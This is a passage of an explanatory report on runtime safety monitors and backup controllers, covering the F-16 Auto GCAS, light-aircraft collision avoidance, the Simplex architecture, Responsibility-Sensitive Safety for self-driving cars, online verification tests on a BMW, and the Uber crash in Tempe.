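The 1.5 seconds must also cover every error in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted recovery. If the computer's estimate of the last safe moment may be up to half a second early or late, a half-second buffer guarantees that the recovery starts in time, between 0 and 1 second before the true last moment. If the estimate may be off by a full second either way, safety requires a one-second buffer, so the recovery will sometimes start 2 seconds early and pilots will object. The designers then have to choose between annoying pilots and missing some rescues.

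### Preventing the crash ranks third

The designers settled that choice in advance by ranking three requirements:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid the collision.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project, a group building open-source versions for light aircraft, shows how the ranking works in practice. If the system cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a recovery based on wrong data could fly the aircraft into the ground. By contrast, the stall protection on Qantas Flight 72 acted on a false reading.

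The second requirement outranks the third because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose a system would prevent 98% of these crashes, but unnecessary recoveries lead pilots to switch it off on half their flights. If the danger is the same on every flight, it prevents only 49%. A system that intervenes less often and would prevent 90% prevents far more crashes if pilots leave it on. This argument is much weaker if pilots cannot switch the system off, although the FAA VAIL Project points out that unnecessary recoveries could still distract or disorient a pilot.

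Interviews with test pilots support the emphasis on false interventions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues spoke to 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but also because it was reliable in tests and its manoeuvre resembles the one pilots learn to do themselves. They also valued two arrowheads on the head-up display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches.

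The sample was a small group of people whose job was to test the system, and one of the researchers, Mark Skoog, was a NASA engineer who had worked on Auto GCAS. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what won over the test pilots than of how a squadron will behave.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them, and that the arrowheads could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. The system's design is based on the assumption that pilots will fly as they did before they had it.

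### Aircraft and pilots saved

The available counts of rescues come from organisations that developed the system:

- AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated.
- Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.
- NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the same numbers as minimums. They come from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced on 2 December that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s.

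To count a recovery as a rescue, someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. In some cases there is little doubt. Lockheed Martin describes a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the falling F-16 upright and began to pull up, and the student woke and pulled harder. If a pilot were only distracted, the case would be harder to classify, because the pilot might have noticed the ground in time.

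The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 has had such a crash in the more than eight years since the system was installed. Warnings had not reduced the crash rate, so this would be stronger evidence than the list of rescues, but the project gives neither a date nor the number of hours flown.

AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe the same figure as a design goal based on past accidents. The system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths if it achieves that rate in service and these crashes cause 75% of the deaths.

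The F-35 has had a version of automatic recovery since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will start fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### Overrides and crashes it cannot prevent

The test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. Skoog, quoted by NLR, says that flight tests changed the team's mind. Even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum height, and a 0.3-second override during a hard pull-up made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet.

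The system now ignores the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot can pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit, as the student in Arizona did. The pilot can also easily cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 lb of force. An accidental nudge of the stick is too weak to cancel it.

The system cannot prevent a crash if the aircraft lacks the speed or height for the manoeuvre, or if the pilot has switched it off. AFRL says that the F-35's version relies on GPS and a terrain database, so a wrong position or a map error can cause the system to fail even if its algorithm is correct. Preventing mid-air collisions requires a different system, which Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed.

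Many older jets do not have Auto GCAS. On 6 January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V during a night mission after the pilot reported a computer fault that hid the aircraft's flight path and height. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so fitting the system requires new wiring, structural work and a special computer. The work may last until 2028. The system might not have saved this pilot, because a fault that corrupted its data might also have made it switch off.

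### Light aircraft: a third of flights interrupted

Small private aircraft crash into the ground far more often than airliners, and the FAA has paid for research on giving them automatic recovery. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a system designed by NASA. Light aircraft cannot climb like fighters, but they fly slowly enough to turn in a small space. The software therefore checks three possible escapes, a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. It intervenes only when the last workable escape is about to become impossible.

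In more than 60,000 simulated cases, the system prevented 98.45% of collisions. Many of the failures happened near stalling speed in steep mountains, where the aircraft had little energy to climb and little room to turn.

The researchers checked the software for false interventions by running it on recorded tracks of Cessna 172s flying around Van Nuys airport in California. The recordings, from January to April 2021, covered 8,241 flights and 3,377 hours. The software would have taken control at least once on 34.05% of the flights, and 6,757 times in total, or about twice an hour.

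General aviation in the United States had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, and Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent 26.2% of them. By that estimate, the system would prevent one fatal accident in roughly 390,000 flight hours. At two activations an hour, pilots would experience nearly 800,000 activations in that time.

Most of the activations happened near runways. A landing aircraft descends towards the ground, and only the pilot's intention distinguishes a landing from the start of a crash. The software therefore ignores threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. In March 2021 this nearly halved activations, from 3,482 to 1,819. But the rectangles were too narrow for pilots practising touch-and-go landings, who come in low and line up just outside them. Errors in the recorded positions also placed some aircraft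 beside the runway when they were on it. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airstrip, which would prevent more false interventions but leave a larger area unprotected.

The true rate of false interventions is probably lower than 34%. Some activations were justified, for example when a pilot practising emergency landings flew very low where there was no runway. The tracks also gave positions at most once a second, so the researchers had to estimate the bank angle, and they did not include the wind.

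The results from actual flights looked better. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations on 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, including low flying and work near airports. The software used live data from the test aircraft's own instruments. But a few dozen flights by a professional team cannot represent the habits of thousands of student pilots, which the replay did include. The replay revealed a weakness that the designers can fix before anyone flies with the system.

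### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance. Its combination of a main controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switching rule is called the Simplex architecture. The pilot is the unproved main controller on the F-16, whereas the pilots on Air France 447 were the backup.

The main controller can also be software. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework that applies the same layout to drones:

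| Part | F-16 | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | The pilot | Fast flight software, bought in or learned from data |
| Monitor | Compares the predicted recovery with the terrain | Checks whether the drone could leave its safe region before the next check |
| Backup controller | An autopilot that rolls level and pulls up | A slower controller that engineers have certified |
| Return of control | When the ground is no longer a threat | When the drone is back inside a smaller region |

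The smaller region gives the main controller some room before the next intervention; otherwise the drone could switch back and forth at the boundary. In the experiments, a widely used autopilot's controller overshot its waypoints at high speed and hit obstacles, and a learned controller sometimes strayed dangerously from its figure-of-eight path. Both flew safely most of the time, so replacing them with the slower backup would have lost much of their performance. With the framework, drones stayed safe in simulation and in real flights, even when the researchers deliberately put bugs into the main controller.

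### Where the switching boundary must lie

A switching rule that simulates the main controller for a few seconds and intervenes if it would cause a crash can act too late, like the cart's one-period check. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that simulating further ahead does not solve the problem, because the path from the point of no return to the crash can still be longer than the simulation.

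The machine must instead stay in what Miller and colleagues call the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. As with the cart, the boundary also needs a margin for sensor errors and the time between checks.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover at NASA to turn this into a general rule. Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition for leaving the main controller in charge, and τ the longest time between checks. A handover condition G describes the states from which the backup can safely take over. The system always satisfies S if three things are true:

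- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- From any safe state, the main controller keeps S true when the monitor checks M at least every τ seconds, and G holds whenever M fails.
- From any state in which G holds, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

One of their examples involves two drones flying towards each other at up to V metres per second. They must stay more than D metres apart, measured either along their path or sideways. The backup moves one drone sideways with acceleration A, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. The other drone may come closer during that time and during one checking interval, so the main controller may stay in charge only while the gap exceeds

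D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With V = 15 m/s, D = 10 m and A = 5 m/s², the sideways move takes 2 seconds. The boundary is at 73 m if the monitor checks every 0.1 s, and at 100 m if it checks once a second. The proof also requires τ to be less than √(2D/A), so the sensors must report at intervals shorter than 2 seconds.

In another example, one drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. The proof requires τ to be no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest permitted speed to its lowest. Slagel and colleagues discovered this limit only while constructing the proof. The switching distance printed for this example appears to contain an error, since it gets shorter as checks become less frequent. A follower that approaches for one full interval before braking needs a gap of

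D + (V_max − V_min)τ + (V_max − V_min)²/(2A)

which gets longer.

### Using the main controller more

A boundary based on the recoverable set can be safe and still cause false interventions. For example, a pilot flying towards a cliff may intend to turn into a side valley. A monitor that checks only a straight pull-up must intervene while the pull-up can still clear the cliff, even if the pilot could safely make the planned turn later. Adding climbing turns to the backup manoeuvres, as NASA did for light aircraft, enlarges the recoverable set and lets the pilot continue for longer.

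Miller and colleagues instead trained a neural network to decide when to switch. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In one version, the network earned one point for each time step in which the main controller was in charge, and it received a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. They calculated how large the penalty must be:

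p = −r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of states, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice, they replaced n with the number of steps in a training run. With γ = 0.995 and 150 steps, the penalty is about −424. A run can earn at most 200 points, and even a crash near the end subtracts at least 200 after discounting. So if a safe strategy exists, the strategy with the highest score is safe.

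This guarantee applies to the best possible strategy, which training may not find. The researchers therefore tested the trained networks and kept only those with no safety violations. In simulations with up to five vehicles, the selected networks stayed safe, even from starting positions they had not trained on. They often used the main controller over 50% more than two standard methods, both of which sometimes allowed violations. But in two scenarios, one with obstacles and one with a fleet of aircraft, a standard method used the main controller more. The results are promising for reducing false interventions, but a network that has passed simulations is less certain to be safe than a switching rule with a proof.

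### ASTM F3269 and learned flight controllers

The standards organisation ASTM International has made this layout a standard practice for aircraft, F3269. In the 2017 version, whose structure Hook and colleagues reproduce, the main controller, whether a person or an autopilot, is a "complex function" and the backup is a recovery function. The stated purpose of the 2021 edition is to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions.

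NASA designed its light-aircraft software around F3269, but certification also depends on older rules for autopilots and terrain warnings. LeClair and colleagues propose sending the recovery commands through an already certified autopilot that keeps its own limits. A fault in the collision software could then cause a wrong manoeuvre at the autopilot's normal rates, but could not drive a control surface to its stop. The pilot must also be able to disconnect the system immediately. The system might still occasionally cause a crash, and LeClair and colleagues suggest weighing that risk against the crashes the system prevents, as regulators already do for systems that keep airliners from colliding with each other.

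Slagel and colleagues say this layout is starting to be used for learned flight controllers. Miller and colleagues count more than 200 papers on runtime assurance since 2020, with applications including learned taxiing, spacecraft docking and formation flight.

In a third example from Slagel and colleagues, an aircraft follows a route that may come from an AI system. It must stay inside a circular area with a warning ring along the edge, where a trusted controller turns it back. At 30 m/s, with a check every 0.5 seconds, the aircraft can fly 15 m into the ring before the turn begins. A turn with a radius of 100 m can carry it another 100 m outwards, so the ring must be at least 115 m wide. The proof does not depend on how the AI system chooses the route, so engineers need not verify that system, but the proof assumes a maximum speed. Engineers must establish that maximum from the aircraft's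 physical limits or enforce it with a separate limiter, because training alone does not guarantee it.

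## Cars: proving a safe following distance

Auto GCAS avoids fixed terrain that is already mapped, but a self-driving car has to avoid other road users, who move and whose intentions it cannot detect. In some situations it has no safe option. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars around it all close in. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car could rule out such situations only by never leaving the car park.

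They work at Mobileye, which develops self-driving and driver-assistance technology, and they proposed a more modest goal. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), are meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, although other drivers may still crash into it. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which obliges people to act with reasonable caution when they could harm others. RSS starts from five informal rules:

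1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because test driving takes too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles of test driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the tests again.

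### A condition and a response

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each precise RSS rule as a condition paired with a response, such as braking to a standstill. The condition depends only on present positions and speeds, so a computer can check it instantly. The rule is sound if the response never leads to a collision when it starts in a state that meets the condition. With a sound rule, the car can therefore confirm that it has a safe response by checking the condition.

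The best-known rule covers a car following another in the same lane. The follower drives at speed v_r and the leader at v_f. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The follower may accelerate at rate a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder.

As in the cart's stopping-distance check, the follower covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 before it brakes and another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) before it stops. Meanwhile the leader travels v_f²/(2b_max), so the gap must cover the difference:

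d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. The proof assumes that b_max is greater than b_min, so the leader always loses speed faster than the follower. The gap may therefore grow at first, but it can only shrink once the follower is faster. This means the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

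While the gap exceeds d, the follower may drive freely. When the gap falls to d, the follower has the response time to react and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The proof covers a whole journey by induction, because every dangerous episode begins at a safe distance, ends at a safe distance or a standstill, and involves no collision.

When several cars are nearby, the follower works out the maximum acceleration each one allows and uses the lowest value. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate whenever another approached fast from behind, it might also have to brake for the car ahead, and it couldn't do both.

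### 43 metres or 18

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| The leader brakes at 4 m/s² at most | 18 m |
| The leader may stop dead | 68 m |
| The follower takes 1 s to respond | 63 m |
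| The follower can brake at only 3 m/s² | 62 m |

The proof holds for every row, so it cannot determine which gap a car should keep. If the follower keeps 18 m but the leader brakes at 8 m/s², then in the formula's worst case the follower hits the leader at a closing speed of about 13 m/s (46 km/h). Whether 18 m is safe therefore depends on how hard cars brake and how much risk is acceptable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the follower cannot know how well the leader's brakes work. A very high b_max covers almost every real car but makes driving extremely defensive, and at the limit the follower treats every moving car as stationary. They argue that regulators should set the values, which may differ for wet roads, ice and snow, or between human and robotic drivers.

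Cars driving toward each other need far more room because their stopping distances add up. With the same values, two cars each travelling at 20 m/s must start responding when they are 136 m apart. RSS lets designers require harder braking from the car on the wrong side of the road.

### Machine-checked proofs

The 2017 proof was written for human readers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the rules of RSS were stated in terms of motion and differential equations but not formalised in logic, so nobody could systematically derive their consequences.

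Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, filled part of this gap. Using KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Selvaraj and colleagues also used, they proved that two cars in one lane never collide under the RSS rules. They treated cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other as separate cases. For the first case, with the follower at x_r and the leader at x_f, the invariant is

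x_r + v_r²/(2b_min) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2b_max)

In words, the follower's stopping point is never beyond the leader's. The proof covers every controller that obeys the rules, however it chooses its speed when the gap is safe. It assumes that the cars start at a safe distance, that their acceleration and braking stay within the stated bounds, and that a car must stop completely before it changes direction. It doesn't cover steering or lane changes.

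Strauss and Mitsch also derived specific controllers from the general model and translated them into Python in a way that preserves the proof. Researchers can run this code in a simulator with monitors that check whether the model allows each observed movement. If a car brakes less well than the model assumes, for example, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies.

### A second backup for when the first one's assumptions fail

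An RSS rule fits easily into the Simplex architecture. Its response is the backup controller, and its condition determines when the monitor switches to that backup. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, added a second backup that takes over when the first one's assumptions fail.

In their example, a car must cross to the shoulder and stop at a given point while three other vehicles drive nearby. The two backups promise different things:

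| | First backup | Second backup |
|---|---|---|
| What it achieves | No collision, and the car stops at the right point | No collision |
| What the others must do | Hold a constant speed | Stay within the legal speed range and keep a safe distance when behind the car |

Eberhart and colleagues proved both guarantees in a logic they designed for such combinations. The proof of safety does not rule out the car switching between controllers forever and never finishing the manoeuvre, so they limit either the number of switches or the time during which the car may switch back.

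They then ran simulations with a research planner from Mazda as the main controller. No collisions occurred, and the car reached its stopping point in every run in which the other vehicles did not brake. In one run, a vehicle braked for half a second just as the car was accelerating to merge. The second backup slowed the car down, the first then took over again, and the car merged as planned. When the other vehicle braked for two seconds, that merge was no longer safe, and the car merged behind another vehicle instead. These runs went better than the second backup's proof guaranteed, since it did not require the car to reach the stopping point at all.

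### Checking each plan against every lawful movement

RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of situation. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimate that ten nearby road users on a five-lane road can produce about 10⁸² distinct situations, even if each variable has only 20 possible values. They therefore check only the situation the car is in, a method called online verification. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an earlier version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

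The software repeats these steps as the car drives:

1. It calculates every place that each nearby road user could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds, allowing for errors in the measured positions and speeds.
2. It takes the path that the ordinary planner proposes and keeps the first part.
3. To this it attaches a fallback, an emergency path that brakes or swerves and ends where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
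4. If the combined path stays clear of all the places from step 1, the car may follow it. Otherwise the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its fallback.

Like the robot arm in Thumm and colleagues' shield, the car starts at a standstill and so always has a verified plan.

The method is practical because it keeps only the first part of the planner's path. The area that another car could reach grows quickly with time and may soon fill the whole road, so a check of the entire path would reject many reasonable plans. The fallback branches off at the last moment when the car can still escape. The software usually finds a new fallback before then, and the car never uses the old one.

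*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) reports that the car made only safe movements in recorded city scenarios, even with a planner that was unaware of other traffic. *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, by the Technical University of Munich, explains that the researchers tested this version, which looked three to six seconds ahead, in simulations built from drives in Munich.

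### Tests on a BMW

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff report 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series. The car avoided a collision in all of them. In the three experiments they describe in detail, each verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the BMW a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of another car, and the fallback stopped it just short of the dummy. In the second, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. It could wait 0.25 seconds longer before swerving than before braking. In the third, the BMW changed lanes at about 12 m/s to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers simulated. These experiments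 show that a real car can carry out the calculated fallbacks, but the traffic was much simpler than on a city street.

To find out how often the software would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17 km route in and near Munich. They made four trips on the afternoon of 13 March 2019 and ran the software on the recordings afterwards. On the trip with the most interventions, it failed to verify a new plan in 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64%:

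| Cause | Attempts | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The driver followed too closely | 26 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road | 3 | Justified |
| The sensors' picture of the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| The software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| The software failed to calculate an existing fallback | 14 | Unjustified |
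| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map into a car park | 7 | Unjustified |

The trips took 23 minutes on average, so 101 attempts correspond to about 23 seconds of driving. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Better maps and software could remove the causes of most unjustified interventions.

It is debatable whether the 18 uncertain cases were false interventions. The data available to the software justified caution, but a car with better sensors might have detected no danger. If these cases count as false interventions, the total rises from 54 to 72. A recording also cannot show how the drivers behind would have reacted if the car had braked.

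### Ice, worn brakes and wrong readings

Both methods depend on numbers that a car can only estimate. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which Intel funded to test and improve RSS, lists many reasons the follower might stop more slowly than expected, or the leader faster. Brakes overheat or get wet, and tyres wear down. The leader may be on cleared tarmac while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. A turning car has less grip left for braking. A leader that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

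Slopes can remove the guarantee. On a 10% downhill gradient, a car whose tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, cannot slow down, so no following distance is enough.

Measurement errors can also make the gap too short. In the 43 m example, a follower that underestimates its own speed by 1 m/s keeps a gap 6 m too short. Overestimating the leader's speed by the same amount shortens the gap by another 2.4 m. Designers can add a margin, but Koopman and colleagues note that a run of bad readings could always exceed it.

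The calculated gap for two cars at 25 m/s ranged from 1.4 m, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a leader that can hardly brake, to 727 m, for a follower on ice behind a leader that may stop dead. A car that always assumed the worst case would leave 727 m at that speed even on a dry summer road, which would make it useless there.

Their remedy is to divide the conditions in which the car may drive into many small sets, such as "flat, dry road" or "steep hill with possible ice". Each set has its own bounds and its own proof. For example, the gap in their table is 40.5 m when both cars have good brakes. The car has to recognise which set it is in, and it can use indirect evidence to do so. When the temperature is near freezing, it switches to the icy set before it reaches a bridge. If a ball rolls into the street, it slows down because a child may follow.

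This lets the car drive less cautiously, but the guarantee now depends on a judgement of probability. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they left the mathematics of switching between sets for later work. The separation is still useful because engineers can test each set's bounds on a track and improve how the car recognises conditions without redoing the proofs.

The same study found a case that the original formula does not cover. Suppose the follower can brake at 8 m/s² and the leader at only 4, with the other values as before. The follower would stop well short of the leader's stopping point, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the follower closes in by 0.9 m during its response time and by another 1.5 m before it slows to the leader's speed, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 m. This case falls outside the 2017 proof, which assumes that the leader brakes harder, but engineers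 who enter realistic values for a heavy lorry ahead can still get an unsafe answer from the proved formula. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for this case, and Pek and Althoff's method also distinguishes the two cases.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy to handle errors in detecting other road users. At least two independent sensor systems must be able to detect every object. If each fails once in about 30,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation has the same weakness as the majority vote on Lufthansa 1829, because fog or low sun may affect both systems at once.

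### Road users who break the rules

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, but their own method assumes that others obey traffic law, for example by not reversing in their lane or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver and predicts a wider range of movements. This helps with a car that is already driving on the wrong side, but it may be too late for one that swerves across the centre line at the last moment.

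Some assumptions concern what people can physically do as well as what the law allows. In the BMW tests, the software assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s² and never move faster than 2 m/s. A pedestrian who starts from a standstill could then cover at most 1.2 m in two seconds. A child running after a ball covers much more. Raising these limits would protect the child, but it would also make the car slow down for many people who are only standing on the pavement.

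Online verification at least states such limits more explicitly than the informal RSS rules, and its designers can move them by changing a parameter.

### Blame and harm

Hasuo sees the way RSS divides responsibility as one of its main attractions. If a vehicle has an accident while following the RSS principles, somebody else is responsible. Manufacturers would then know the limits of their liability, which are now vague enough to discourage them from deploying self-driving cars. Pek and Althoff similarly say that if a collision occurs despite their software, the manufacturer can prove that another road user broke the law.

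However, a car can be blameless in a crash that still hurts someone. The following-distance rule allows the lead car to brake as hard as b_max at any time, for any reason. If a self-driving car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s² with a human driver 18 m behind, the resulting crash could be as severe as the one calculated above. Under the rule, the human driver would be at fault.

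Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have a partial answer. Their fifth rule obliges a car to avoid any accident it safely can, whoever is at fault, and they want cars to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. But the fifth rule does not help with the shadow, because the car is responding to an accident it has wrongly predicted. A regulator would therefore need to count all crashes and injuries involving self-driving cars, including those where others are at fault under the rules.

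### The cost of caution

Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5 m long cars can carry about 3,100 an hour with 18 m gaps, but only about 1,500 with 43 m gaps. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap, and the self-driving car then has to brake to restore its distance. In the Munich recordings, following too closely was the most common justified reason for an intervention, which suggests that people often accept shorter gaps.

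The designers of RSS require rules to be useful as well as safe. One of their examples of a bad rule lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust their speed, which would leave the car stuck in heavy traffic. Their later paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), addresses traffic flow directly. It also adapts RSS to systems that assist human drivers, replacing the original braking pattern, which suits a robot, with a different one. The guarantee still holds, but only if all road users comply with RSS. Until then, most of the delay falls on the cautious car, though the drivers around it also benefit.

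### IEEE 2846

The engineering association IEEE has a standard, IEEE 2846, that sets out a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about how other road users may foreseeably behave in certain driving scenarios (*Overview of P2846*, 2022). The assumptions concern movement, such as speed and acceleration, and cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. Developers must consider them in their safety models, but may use RSS, another model or a combination.

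A requirement to assume some maximum braking for the car ahead does not set the value, which could be, for example, 4 or 8 m/s². A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives developers methods for choosing values that suit a scenario, updating them as the situation changes and validating the choice (IEEE, 2024). It is a recommended practice, and IEEE states that complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had hoped regulators would set the values, but these documents instead give manufacturers a common list of assumptions and a method for justifying their own values.

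IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which it says adds more scenarios and road users. According to IEEE, the working group has no other projects under way.

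## Robotaxis and assisted cars: checking the output of a learned driver

RSS and online verification both use a list of nearby road users, with each one's position and speed. A self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, had such a list on the night of 18 March 2018. The list included Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, for 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. The car's software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

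The car was a Volvo XC90 running driving software that Uber was still developing. It was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

### Tempe: detected early, recognised late

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software made of Herzberg:

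| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between staying put and driving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane | None |
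| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays put, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

As Herzberg crossed the road, the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. With only one position, it predicted that she would stay there. When a classification lasted longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. A collision check that relied on these predictions had no collision to detect until she was in front of the car.

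Uber had also restricted the car's braking. Its engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on "jerk"). They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software suppressed its planned braking for one second after detecting an emergency. This gave the software time to confirm the danger and the operator time to take over. If, after that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

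A rough calculation shows how much each restriction mattered. Within its limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph. It was almost 50 m away 2.5 seconds before the impact, so braking then would have stopped it in time. At 1.2 seconds it had only 22 m left. Without the one-second suppression, but with the same jerk limit, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The jerk limit therefore increased the impact speed more than the suppression did, and the late recognition increased it more than either.

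The designers of Auto GCAS, a system for fighter jets, also worried about false interventions, but they let the system wait only while the aircraft still had time to recover. Uber's one-second wait began when ordinary braking was no longer enough.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could have served as a separate check, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. The NTSB concluded that switching off these systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety.

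The operator was then the only backup during the second when the system suppressed braking. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But people who monitor a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car.

Uber reversed most of these choices. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and braked immediately in an emergency, even when this could only soften the impact. Uber also changed the radar frequency and set priorities for braking commands so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber reported no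 increase in false alarms, but this is weak evidence about ordinary traffic because by then the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### Who has to cope with a failure

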